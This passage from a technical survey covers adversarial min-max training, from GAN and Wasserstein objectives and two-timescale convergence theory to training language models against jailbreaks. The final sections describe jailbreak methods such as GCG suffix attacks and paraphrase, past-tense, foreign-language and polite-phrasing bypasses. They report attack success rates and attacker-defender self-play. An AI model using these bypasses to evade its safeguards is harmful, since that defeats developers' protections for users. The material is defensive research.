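This objective penalizes mode collapse only lightly. It is infinite if the generator produces samples that could never occur in the data, but only 0.26 if the generator reproduces half of the data perfectly and leaves out the rest. Arjovsky and Bottou say this asymmetry is why GANs tend to make good-looking samples with too little variety.

The non-saturating loss doesn't make a near-perfect discriminator safe to train against. In the same experiment with a frozen generator, its gradients grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, and updates using them clearly lowered sample quality. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that the updates can have infinite variance, but under an assumption about independent errors that they admit is too strong.

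### Wasserstein critics

Another solution is to change the payoff so that a better adversary gives a better gradient. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the discriminator with a critic C, which returns any real number instead of a probability:

f(θ, w) = E[C(x)] − E[C(G(z))]

The critic's slope may not exceed 1 anywhere. Under this limit, the largest possible value of the critic's objective is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. This distance is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves.

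Wasserstein GAN's main example has real samples spread evenly along a vertical line at position 0 and generated samples along a parallel line at position θ. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except 0, so it doesn't indicate which way to move the generated line. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks as the lines get closer. If the critic is C(x) = −yx₁, where x₁ is the horizontal position and y is between −1 and 1, the payoff is yθ. This is the toy game with θ in place of x, so a critic that learns in small steps can make the generator cycle around θ = 0.

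Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, with the optimal critic held fixed, the generator's gradient equals the gradient of the Wasserstein distance wherever both exist. They concluded that one should train the critic to optimality, but in their experiments they took five critic steps per generator step. They limited the critic's slope by clipping every weight to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called a "clearly terrible way" to do it. WGAN-GP, a popular successor, instead adds a gradient penalty to the critic's loss for slopes other than 1.

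The success of Wasserstein GANs does not seem to come from the Wasserstein distance. Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, found that the usual critics approximate the distance poorly and that a method with a closer approximation produces worse images. One reason is that training compares small batches. Suppose the data takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and each batch contains one sample. The average distance between a real batch and a generated batch is then 0.89 for a perfect generator, but only 0.67 for a generator that always returns 0. The equivalent for images is a generator that produces blurry averages. A second reason is that the distance compares images pixel by pixel, which matches human judgement poorly.

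### Evidence that training does not follow the divergence

Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017) turned the parallel-lines example into an experiment in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*. They placed the training data on a random line in a high-dimensional space and used a generator that could produce only a line. The discriminator was a small network with one hidden layer. Each run had 200,000 generator steps, with five discriminator updates per step, and they averaged the results over 1,000 runs per setting. They measured success by the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the real and generated samples.

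The non-saturating GAN moved its line onto the data, even though the Jensen-Shannon divergence gives no useful gradient in this setting. It did worse in higher dimensions at the same learning rate. It also did worse with 100 discriminator updates per step than with 1, 5 or 10, so bringing the adversary closer to a best response hurt the generator.

Penalties on the discriminator's gradient, including the one designed for Wasserstein GANs, made training more reliable. On three image datasets, non-saturating GANs with these penalties performed about as well as WGAN-GP while using one discriminator update per step instead of five. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the benefit of such penalties does not depend on the divergence that motivated them. The experiments are good evidence that a GAN can succeed without descending its theoretical loss, but weaker evidence about why, since a small discriminator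 after five updates may provide a smoother loss than the optimal discriminator would.

#### Implicit competitive regularization

In *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs*, Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) start from a dilemma about the discriminator. If it is unrestricted, it can always become perfect, so its optimum does not distinguish good generators from bad ones. If it is restricted, it needs a measure of image similarity, and nobody has one that matches human vision. They argue that GANs work because the generator and discriminator train simultaneously, which can stabilize points that would not be stable if only one player were learning.

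Their example is the payoff x² + 10xy + y², where one player adjusts x to lower the payoff and the adversary adjusts y to raise it. For any fixed x, the adversary can make the payoff arbitrarily large by increasing y, so the best-response loss φ is infinite everywhere and gives no information about where training ends. Yet if both players take gradient steps, with a step size of 0.09 for x and 0.01 for y, they converge to (0, 0). When x = 0, y = 0 is the adversary's worst choice, but the adversary stays near it because the other player adjusts x in response to every move away. With a step size of 0.03 for both players, they diverge.

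They looked for the same effect in a GAN trained on MNIST for 9,000 steps, by which time it produced good images. When they froze the generator and kept training the discriminator, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to nearly zero. When they kept training both, the losses stayed roughly stable, although training would still have diverged eventually. The good generator was therefore not at an equilibrium, because the discriminator could still improve against it. The overtrained discriminator was also fragile, as its loss rose rapidly after only a few generator steps.

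This does not explain why the stabilized generators should be the good ones. Schäfer and colleagues hypothesize that a discriminator learns faster from flaws that people find more obvious, so the generators that it takes longest to beat produce the best-looking images. They stopped training on CIFAR-10 at different points and trained a new discriminator against each frozen generator. All the discriminators became nearly perfect, but they took longer against generators with better images. This supports the hypothesis, though Schäfer and colleagues leave a thorough test to later work.

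They then tried to strengthen the effect with competitive gradient descent, in which each player's step takes the other's simultaneous step into account. The players' updates are the Nash equilibrium of a local approximation of the game:

- x minimizes x·∇ₓf + xᵀ(∇²ₓᵧf)y + ‖x‖²/2η
- y maximizes y·∇ᵧf + yᵀ(∇²ᵧₓf)x − ‖y‖²/2η

Here x and y are the steps and η is the step size. Without the middle terms, these would be ordinary gradient steps. On CIFAR-10, this method with the Wasserstein payoff and no limit on the critic's slope beat WGAN-GP by about 10% on inception score, an automatic measure of how recognizable and varied images are. Without the slope limit, the largest payoff is no longer the Wasserstein distance and can be infinite, so the result is hard to explain as descent on φ. But the method also changes the optimizer, so the gain is only indirect evidence for their explanation.

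### Unrolled GANs

An earlier method points the other way. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to bring the generator's loss closer to the one it would face against an optimal discriminator. Before each generator update, they simulate K discriminator steps from the current weights w, which gives weights w_K that depend on θ. The generator then descends

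f_K(θ, w) = f(θ, w_K(θ, w)),

and its gradient includes the response term. The real discriminator takes only its usual single step. With K = 0 this is an ordinary GAN. As K grows, w_K approaches a local optimum, where the response term is zero.

In the toy game, one simulated step of size α adds αx² to the model's loss, which damps the cycle in the same way as Hamm and Mehra's penalty.

If the generator collapses to one kind of sample, the discriminator will soon mark that kind as fake. The response term represents this reaction, and the unrolled loss already includes its effect on the generator. Metz and colleagues tested this on images made of three MNIST digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. The table gives the average number of combinations that the generator produced at least once in 25,600 samples.

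| Discriminator size | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| One half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

Unrolling helped most when the discriminator was small. Reasonably large networks covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling, so these results come from a setting chosen to make ordinary GANs fail.

A second test separated the effect of the response term from that of a better-trained discriminator. On a simple dataset of eight clusters in a circle, training became stable at three unrolling steps with or without the response term, probably because the discriminator was already close to its optimum. Metz and colleagues then took five generator steps per discriminator step, so the discriminator lagged behind. Training then needed five unrolling steps to become stable with the response term and ten without it.

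These results are compatible with those of Fedus and colleagues and Schäfer and colleagues. A discriminator trained fully against one frozen generator can become perfect and therefore useless for training the generator, whereas simulating a few steps shows how the discriminator would react without training it that far. Competitive gradient descent also anticipates the opponent's reaction. Training against past discriminators did not work as a substitute. When Metz and colleagues trained the generator against a group of five, training became less stable the older the discriminators were, because the generator could exploit their fixed errors.

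### Adversarial losses in 2025 and 2026

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as image generators, but adversarial losses are still in use. The newer methods also apply some of the lessons from the earlier work on divergences and unrolling.

*The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simplified GAN called R3GAN. Its loss compares the discriminator's score for each generated sample with the score for a real one, which discourages the generator from crowding all its samples just past a single decision boundary. Two penalties, one on real samples and one on generated ones, keep the discriminator's gradient small.

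Huang and colleagues, who developed R3GAN, proved that the two players converge if they start close enough to the equilibrium and take small enough steps, without treating training as descent on a divergence. The proof requires only one penalty, but in their experiments training diverged early when they penalized the discriminator only on real samples. With penalties on both real and generated samples, a generator trained with R3GAN's loss produced all 1,000 combinations of three MNIST digits, while one trained with the classic loss produced 693. On face images, R3GAN achieved a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a leading older GAN. FID measures the difference between real and generated images, so lower is better. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN's loss to train a faster solver for diffusion models.

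Most of the recent adversarial methods are for distillation. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise over many steps, and distillation trains a student model to do the same in one or a few steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) surveys many such methods for images and video in which a discriminator compares the student's outputs with real data or with the teacher's samples.

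*NitroFusion2* (2026) still uses the 2014 payoff, but it adds noise to both kinds of sample before the discriminator sees them. Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding noise in 2017 because it makes the two distributions overlap, so that even an optimal discriminator gives a usable gradient. Most of the discriminator is also fixed. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) calls it common practice to build the discriminator by freezing a copy of a diffusion model and training only small additional networks, or heads, on top.

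Many methods combine the adversarial loss with a divergence. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) adds the non-saturating loss to score distillation, which minimizes KL(q‖p) between the student's distribution q and the teacher's distribution p. The gradient of the score distillation loss depends on how q changes from point to point, which a separate network estimates from the student's samples. Like a discriminator, this network must be updated as the student changes, so the student's updates depend on the network's current state even though the loss is written as a fixed objective. *VA-TDM* (2026) makes this connection explicit by deriving distillation methods from an adversarial game with an equilibrium where student and teacher match.

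*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) distils text-to-image models with a single adversarial loss and no divergence term. Its one-step students reached an FID of 11.03 for SDXL and 13.73 for SD3.5-M, better than the multi-step teachers. The critic works on a random mixture of image features. When this mixture stayed fixed, quality declined over long runs. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the generator and critic adapting to that one mixture, so they redraw it periodically, which deliberately changes the generator's loss during training.

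*Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (2026) replaces the GAN loss with one that needs no trained discriminator, citing the instability of GAN losses and the tuning they need. The new loss compares real and generated images using the features of many randomly initialized networks, and it cuts the number of training iterations by up to 80%.

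## Updating the adversary faster than the model

A learned adversary falls behind because the model keeps changing while the adversary learns. One remedy is to let both players learn gradually but give the adversary larger steps. Each round of two-timescale gradient descent ascent is

θ ← θ − η ∇θ f(θ, δ)

δ ← δ + τη ∇δ f(θ, δ)

followed by a projection of δ back onto the allowed set. Here δ can be a stored attack or the weights of an attack network. The timescale ratio τ is the adversary's step size divided by the model's. For small steps, as Jin and colleagues point out, a ratio of τ has about the same effect as taking τ ascent steps for every descent step. At τ = 1 this is the equal-speed training that cycles in the toy game. As τ grows, the adversary has more time to finish its search before the model moves, so one might expect it to approach a best-response adversary.

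### The toy game with a fast adversary

When the steps are very small, the updates turn into a pair of differential equations, the form that Doan (2021) analyses in *Convergence Rates of Two-Time-Scale Gradient Descent-Ascent Dynamics*. For the payoff xy they are

dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = τx,

with y held between −1 and 1. As long as y is strictly between its limits, τx² + y² stays constant, because its rate of change is −2τxy + 2τxy = 0. Starting from x = 1 and y = 0, the constant is τ. For τ ≥ 1 the run then goes as follows:

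1. y rises to 1, by which time x has fallen only to √(1 − 1/τ).
2. y stays at 1 while x falls to 0 at constant speed, as it would against a best-response adversary.
3. Once x is negative, y falls. At x = 0 and y = 1 the constant was 1, so |x| peaks at 1/√τ, when y = 0.
4. y reaches −1 just as x returns to 0, and the other half of the lap mirrors this one.

| τ | Time until x first reaches 0 | Largest distance from 0 afterwards | Time per lap |
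|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.571 | 1 | 6.28 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Making the adversary a hundred times faster shrinks the swings tenfold, but no finite τ stops them. The adversary doesn't track its best response during the cycle. When |x| is largest, y is 0, although the best response is 1 or −1. This weakens the attack only slightly, because all attacks are about equally good when x is close to 0. The shortfall φ(x) − xy never exceeds 1.3/√τ.

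Exact best responses would keep x closer to the minimum. With a model step of 0.0001 and an adversary step of 1, the step ratio τ is 10,000 and x ends up swinging between about −0.01 and 0.01. A best-response adversary with the same model step keeps x within 0.0001 of the minimum.

### Convergence when the attack problem is concave

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2020), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, worked out how many steps this kind of training needs. Their first theorem makes these assumptions:

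- The payoff is ℓ-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most ℓ times the distance that θ and δ move.
- The payoff is μ-strongly concave in the attack, so it curves downward by at least μ in every direction of δ.
- The allowed attacks form a convex set with diameter D.

The payoff need not be convex in θ. The condition number κ = ℓ/μ is at least 1, and it is large when the attack problem's curvature in some directions is far below the smoothness bound ℓ. Strong concavity makes the worst attack unique, so φ has a gradient everywhere. The goal is to find an ε-stationary point, where ‖∇φ(θ)‖ ≤ ε, though this point need not be near the minimum of φ.

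Lin, Jin and Jordan (2025) give a simpler proof in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*. The adversary's step is 1/ℓ and the model's is 1/(16(κ+1)²ℓ), so τ = 16(κ+1)². The number of gradient evaluations is then of order

(κ²ℓΔ + κℓ²D²)/ε²,

where Δ is how far φ starts above its minimum. With κ = 10, τ is 1,936. Halving ε quadruples the work.

#### The tracking error

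The proof follows the squared distance e between the current attack and the worst one. When the model moves, the worst attack moves at most κ times as far, so a slow model gives the adversary a slow target. Each ascent step closes part of the distance. Together these two effects give

eₜ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + 4κ³ℓ²η²) eₜ₋₁ + 4κ³η² ‖∇φ(θₜ₋₁)‖².

With the prescribed η, the term 4κ³ℓ²η² is below 1/(64κ), so the error still shrinks by a fraction of almost 1/(2κ) per step. The last term is the new error introduced when the model moves.

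An attack at distance √e from the worst one changes the model's gradient by at most ℓ√e. The model therefore performs inexact gradient descent on φ, and over T steps

φ(θ_T₊₁) − φ(θ₀) ≤ −(7η/16) Σ‖∇φ(θₜ)‖² + (9ηℓ²/16) Σeₜ.

Summing the first inequality shows that ℓ²Σeₜ is at most 1/31 of Σ‖∇φ‖², plus a constant for the initial error. Tracking errors after the start thus cancel only about 4% of the progress. Since φ can fall by at most Δ, the average squared gradient must shrink in proportion to 1/T.

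In the penalized toy game, the payoff xy − y²/4 is strongly concave in y. The adversary's equation becomes dy/dt = τ(x − y/2), and the extra term, −τy/2, damps the cycle. The pair (x, y) now converges to (0, 0) for every positive τ, and it does so without oscillating when τ is above 16.

#### Attacks that tie for worst

The original toy game is linear in y, so it is concave but not strongly concave. Lin and colleagues cover this case too, and even name the toy game as an example, under the further assumption that the slope of f in θ is at most L. The function φ can then have corners, which calls for another definition of stationarity. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so a test for small slopes would reject every point but the exact minimum. The theorem instead measures the gradient of a smoothed φ, the Moreau envelope:

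φ̃(θ) = min over θ′ of φ(θ′) + ℓ‖θ′ − θ‖²

For |x| with ℓ = 1, this is the toy game's penalized loss with γ = 0.5, which equals x² near zero. For ε below 1, x is ε-stationary if |x| ≤ ε/2.

The distance to the worst attack is no longer a useful measure of error, because the worst attack can jump from 1 to −1 as x crosses zero. Lin and colleagues use the shortfall φ(θ) − f(θ, δ) instead. They divide the run into blocks of B steps, during which the model moves so little that the adversary faces almost the same concave problem throughout. The average shortfall is at most

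η(B + 1)L² + ℓD²/(2B) + (initial shortfall)/(T + 1).

Longer blocks give the adversary more time, which reduces the second term, but they also let the model move further, which increases the first. With the best block length, the average shortfall is proportional to √η. The toy game has the same square-root scaling, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√τ when the adversary's step is fixed.

To bring the gradient of φ̃ down to ε, the proof requires a shortfall of order ε². The model's step must then be of order ε⁴ and τ of order ε⁻⁴, and the total number of gradient evaluations is of order ε⁻⁶. For the toy game at ε = 0.1, the theorem gives a ratio of about 160 million, although a few hundred would be enough.

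The guarantee holds on average over the run, and the algorithm returns the parameters from a randomly chosen step. A guarantee only that training visits a stationary point would mean little, because in the toy game x passes through zero twice per lap even at τ = 1. The guarantee covers only θ, so the attack may keep changing, as y does.

#### Cost and scope

In theory, a fast learned adversary saves no computation overall compared with a best-response adversary. Lin and colleagues list the same rates, up to logarithmic factors, for a method that nearly solves the maximization before every model step, and more complicated methods need only about ε⁻³ evaluations in the concave case. The learned adversary uses less computation per model step, but the model takes smaller steps and so needs more of them. With exact attacks and κ = 10, φ is smooth enough for a model step of about 1/(20ℓ), almost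 a hundred times the step in the theorem.

Lin and colleagues found that the simple method consistently converged faster than near-exact maximization on six datasets for robust logistic regression, with the ratio tuned among 10, 100 and 1,000. It also outperformed the Adam and RMSprop optimizers at training a Wasserstein GAN with a linear generator, but did worse than both when the generator was a small neural network.

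The 2025 paper extends the theory to payoffs with kinks, such as those of ReLU networks. The rates become about ε⁻⁶ under strong concavity and ε⁻⁸ under plain concavity. The theory still requires the payoff to be concave in the attack. Lin and colleagues cite robust neural network training as a typical application, but the restart experiments of Mądry and colleagues showed that the loss of such networks is not concave in the attack. The payoff is generally not concave in the weights of an attack network either. The theorems therefore explain how a fast adversary can work, but don't prove that it works for deep networks.

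### How large the ratio has to be

Recent theory replaces strong concavity with the weaker Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition:

½‖∇δ f(θ, δ)‖² ≥ μ(φ(θ) − f(θ, δ))

The adversary's gradient can then be zero only at a globally worst-case attack, so gradient ascent against a fixed model always finds one. The payoff may still be non-concave, and several attacks may tie for worst.

Doan proved that if the model's problem also satisfies a PL condition, and a solution exists, the continuous-time dynamics converge exponentially at a suitable ratio. The ratio in the theorem is 10L²/μ², where L now measures how strongly each player's choice affects the other's gradient. The proof shows that a weighted sum of the adversary's shortfall and the excess of φ over its minimum always falls, even though one term may temporarily rise.

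Training can fail to converge when the model and the adversary update at equal speeds. Mourrat (2026), in *PL conditions do not guarantee convergence of gradient descent-ascent dynamics*, constructed a smooth payoff in two variables that satisfies both PL conditions but has starting points from which training circles forever. The result holds even if the payoff is strongly convex in the model's variable. Runs that start close enough to the solution converge, so checking stability near the solution would not reveal the problem.

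Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, extended the idea to discrete steps and to every ratio below a constant times κ². In this construction φ is a simple quadratic, which gradient descent against a best-response adversary would minimize easily. The adversary has extra variables whose effect it can always cancel when it maximizes fully, so they don't change φ. During training, though, these variables lag behind and keep the model rotating around the minimum, so the norm of φ's gradient stays above a fixed level at every step.

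Too large a ratio also slows training. The adversary's step size cannot grow indefinitely, so raising the ratio further means shrinking the model's. Ha proved that above order κ² the number of steps needed grows at least in proportion to τ. The best fixed ratio is therefore of order κ², and tuning a fixed ratio and nonincreasing step sizes cannot improve on the resulting κ²ε⁻² steps. A modified method called Smoothed-AGDA needs only about κε⁻². Ha's cycling example satisfies the PL condition but is not strongly concave, so a smaller ratio may be enough for strongly concave games. According to a 2022 result that Ha cites, a ratio of order κ is enough for these games close to a solution.

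Nobody knows κ for a deep network, even where the condition holds. *Orthogonal Updates for the Win* (2026) therefore proposes an algorithm that adapts the separation between the two players during training.

### Local minimax points

Without concavity or a PL condition, the most one can usually hope for is a point that looks like a solution from nearby. Jin and colleagues defined such points for games in which the model commits first. A pair (θ*, δ*) is a local minimax point if

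- δ* is a local maximum of the payoff when the model is fixed at θ*, and
- for every small enough radius r, θ* is a local minimum of the largest loss over attacks within r of δ*.

Every local Nash equilibrium satisfies this definition, but some local minimax points are not local Nash equilibria. Jin and colleagues give the example f = −x² + 5xy − y² at (0, 0). If y stayed at 0, the model could lower its loss by moving x in either direction. But the adversary's best response is y = 2.5x, which gives φ(x) = 5.25x², so the model does best at x = 0.

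There is a test based on second derivatives. A critical point, where both players' gradients are zero, is a strict local minimax point if ∇²δδf is negative definite and

∇²θθf − ∇²θδf (∇²δδf)⁻¹ ∇²δθf

is positive definite. The second expression is the curvature of the loss when the adversary adjusts its attack to each small change in the model. In the example it is −2 + 12.5 = 10.5, whereas a frozen attack would leave only the −2.

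#### Which points a fast adversary makes stable

In the same example, the continuous-time updates are

dx/dt = 2x − 5y and dy/dt = τ(5x − 2y).

They converge to (0, 0) if τ is above 1, circle it if τ is exactly 1, and spiral away if τ is lower. The threshold depends on the game. For −100x² + 25xy − y², φ is 56.25x², which also has its minimum at 0, but τ has to exceed 100. Jin and colleagues proved that no single ratio works for every game. They also proved that as τ goes to infinity, the stable points become exactly the strict local minimax points, except possibly at points where the payoff has no curvature in some direction of the attack.

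Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, showed that a finite ratio of the adversary's learning rate to the model's is enough. A sufficiently regular critical point is stable at every ratio above some finite threshold τ* if and only if it is a strict local minimax point. Any other stable critical point becomes unstable above some finite ratio. The paper gives a way to compute the threshold, but the computation uses the second derivatives at the solution, which a designer doesn't have before training. The result is also local, so it applies only to runs that get close enough to the point.

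Fiez, Ratliff and colleagues (2021) show in *Global Convergence to Local Minmax Equilibrium in Classes of Nonconvex Zero-Sum Games* that when the adversary's problem satisfies the PL condition or is strongly concave, the only locally stable points are strict local minimax points.

The exception for zero curvature matters in practice. The toy game's solution (0, 0) is a local minimax point, but xy has no curvature in y, and no finite τ makes training converge there. Attack networks often have redundant weights that can be changed together without changing the attack, so the payoff is also flat in those directions. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (Zhang, Poupart and Yu, 2020) similarly found that gradient algorithms can converge to local minimax points in nondegenerate cases but often fail in general.

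### Two learning rates for GANs

Wasserstein GANs speed up the adversary by taking several critic steps per generator step. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) instead gave the two networks separate learning rates. They drew on a reinforcement learning result that training an actor (the policy) and a critic (which evaluates it) reaches a stationary equilibrium if the critic learns faster.

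They reasoned, much as in the tracking argument, that a discriminator that converges against a fixed generator should still converge if the generator changes slowly enough. From this they proved convergence to a local Nash equilibrium for both stochastic gradient descent and Adam. The survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the theorem rests on five assumptions. Lin and colleagues call these conditions strong and note that the result gives no convergence rate. A local Nash equilibrium may also not exist, and experiments by Schäfer and colleagues suggest that good generators are often not at such an equilibrium.

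The paper also introduced the Fréchet inception distance to compare the results. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) reports that the rule outperformed conventional training on several datasets, both for a standard convolutional GAN and for WGAN-GP. This is good evidence that separate learning rates are worth tuning, but weaker evidence for the theory, because better images don't show that training reached an equilibrium.

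A faster discriminator can make a GAN worse. Fedus and colleagues got worse results with 100 discriminator updates per generator step than with five. An example from Schäfer and colleagues, x² + 10xy + y², suggests one possible reason. Training on this function converges to (0, 0) only if the adversary is slower than the model. The point is not a local minimax point, so by Fiez and Ratliff's theorem, a fast enough adversary makes it unstable. If good generators are at points of this kind, a discriminator much faster than the generator would drive training away from them.

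Fiez and Ratliff proved that, under common assumptions about GANs, training with a gradient penalty on the discriminator converges locally for every positive timescale ratio τ. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and photographs of faces showed that timescale separation can still improve performance and stability, with a trade-off between τ and the strength of the penalty.

### When the adversary tracks the wrong attack

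Like the stored perturbations described earlier, a fast adversary that climbs the loss from its last attack can get stuck on a lower peak. That peak can also disappear as the model changes. A payoff from Jin and colleagues can show both problems:

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y

Let y range from −2π to 2π. At x = 0, the attacks y = π and y = −π tie for worst, with a loss of 1. Moving x in either direction raises the loss under one of them, so the worst-case loss φ has its minimum at x = 0. A best-response adversary would keep the model within about one step of that minimum.

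Suppose the adversary is at y = π and moves infinitely fast, so that it always stays on its peak. The slope in x, 0.2y, is positive, so the model lowers x. As x falls, the peak moves from π toward π/2, and at x = −5 it vanishes. The adversary then slides to y = −2π, where the slope in x is negative, and the model starts raising x.

| Stage | Attack | Loss under the attack | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
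| x falls from 0 to −5 | π to π/2 | 1 to −1.57 | 1 to 5.28 |
| The peak vanishes | π/2 to −2π | −1.57 to 5.28 | 5.28 |
| x rises from −5 to 0 | −2π | 5.28 to −1 | 5.28 to 1 |
| x passes 0 | −2π to −π | −1 to 1 | 1 |

The same thing then happens in the opposite direction. The model continues to x = 5, where the peak that started at −π vanishes, and the model turns back. It moves back and forth between −5 and 5 forever, passing the minimax point each time. In the first stage, the training loss falls steadily while the worst-case loss rises to more than five times its starting value.

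While the adversary stays on one peak inside the allowed range, the response term is zero and the model descends the height of that peak, which is a function of x. The function differs between peaks, and which peak the adversary is on depends on the history of the run. At x = −1, the model moves left if the attack is near π and right if it is at −2π. So even an infinitely fast adversary has a state that affects the model's update, unlike an adversary that finds the global maximum from scratch each time.

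This game has no local minimax point. Its only critical point is (0, 0), where y = 0 is the adversary's worst nearby choice instead of its best. Jin and colleagues proved that local minimax points may not exist even when a global one does, and that a global minimax point may not be a critical point. In ordinary minimization, by contrast, a global minimum is always a local minimum.

### Spurious attractors and hardness

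Other algorithms can get trapped in similar loops. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) found in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that a broad class of gradient-based methods all behave like the same system of differential equations in the long run. An attractor of that system, a set that draws in nearby runs, also draws in the algorithms with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Some attractors contain no critical point of the game, so a run that enters one never settles at a solution. Hsieh and colleagues call these attractors spurious and give two-variable examples with almost bilinear payoffs, such as a slightly altered xy.

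A cleverer algorithm could avoid some of these traps, but probably not all of them efficiently. According to Lin and colleagues, *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Constantinos Daskalakis, Stratis Skoulakis and Manolis Zampetakis, 2021) shows that deciding whether an approximate min-max point exists is NP-hard when the payoff is smooth but neither convex in the model nor concave in the attack. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can do this for every such game. Ha also cites 2026 work by Martino Bernasconi and others on games with quadratic payoffs, according to which even finding an approximate stationary point can be hard. With only one player, by contrast, gradient descent on a smooth function bounded below finds an approximate stationary point in about ε⁻² steps.

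These hardness results concern worst-case games, and a particular network may be much easier to train. They are also no reason to prefer best-response adversaries, since finding the exact worst attack on a deep network is NP-hard.

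## Language models trained against learned attackers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse. Developers can train a model against jailbreaks much as they train a classifier against perturbed images, but the worst-case loss φ is harder to define and compute for text.

A prompt is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot change it by a small amount in the direction of a gradient. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to write a 20-token suffix. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) judge that searching for adversarial suffixes takes too much computation to do during training. An earlier method, R2D2, trained on suffixes found with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG),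 an attack that swaps tokens one at a time. R2D2 reused attacks for several training steps to save computation, but each attack still took 2,570 forward and backward passes.

The set of allowed attacks has no agreed boundary either. An attacker can add text, translate the request or wrap it in a story, and no number limits these changes the way ε limits a perturbation. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether the answer is harmful, because there is no label that determines whether an attack worked. The judge's verdicts therefore become part of the payoff f.

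### Perturbing embeddings and activations

The nearest equivalent to a best-response adversary attacks the numbers inside the model. A language model first converts each token into a vector called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues perturb these vectors by at most 5% to 10% of their average length, usually too little to turn one token into another. At every training step, ten gradient steps make a particular harmful answer b more likely. The model then takes a step to lower

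−log p(a | x + δ) + log p(b | x + δ),

where a is a refusal, x is the embedded prompt and δ is the perturbation. The attack starts afresh each time, so the expected update depends on θ alone. But the attacker only raises the probability of b, while the model's loss also contains a. The game is therefore non-zero-sum, and the update omits a response term that need not be zero.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's internal activations instead. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) used it to defend against failures without having examples of them. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) aimed the attack at specific harmful answers and perturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit. Its attacker minimizes the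 model's loss with the harmful and harmless answers swapped. For the loss above, the swap reverses the sign, so the game is zero-sum. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) writes the method as a min-max problem and solves it with 16 attack steps followed by four model steps, so only the first model step uses an attack computed against the current model.

These methods take relatively little computation and work well against several kinds of real prompt. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, GCG succeeded 19.7% of the time against Llama 3 8B, an open model. Refusal training alone reduced this to 3.9%, and adding embedding and latent attacks reduced it to 0.9%. The full method took nine times as much computation as refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as much. Xhonneux and colleagues found no gain in robustness when they trained without attacks, so the perturbations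 matter. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a sample of only four models.

A model that is robust to small perturbations can still fail on a paraphrase, because a paraphrase can be far from the original prompt in embedding space. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models remain vulnerable to requests in the past tense or in another language. They attribute this to the narrow range of training prompts, so they generate more varied prompts with a diffusion language model and combine them with embedding attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another remedy, MixAT, which adds some attacks made of real tokens.

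Xhonneux and colleagues found the same weakness in their own models. The training requests were mostly blunt commands, and the models learned to refuse that style. They would refuse a harmless command yet answer a harmful request that began politely.

### Two language models and a judge

Four recent systems share a basic arrangement in which a language model acts as the attacker and rewrites a whole seed prompt, the defender answers, and a judge evaluates the result. Gradients cannot pass through sampled text, so the attacker and defender both learn by reinforcement learning or a related method, which raises the probability of outputs that the judge favours.

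These attackers receive the seed but not the defender's gradient. Like an attack network that receives only the image, they have to store whatever they learn about the defender in their weights. A defender could win most such games by refusing everything, so all four systems include harmless seeds and reward the defender for answering them.

### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, first released in June 2025, uses a single network for both players. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, describe the training step:

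1. Freeze a copy of the network and draw a batch of seeds, half of them harmful and half harmless.
2. With attacker instructions, the copy rewrites half of each kind. The rest stay as they are.
3. With defender instructions, it answers all the prompts.
4. A judge called WildGuard labels whether each prompt is harmful, whether each answer is harmful and whether each answer is a refusal.
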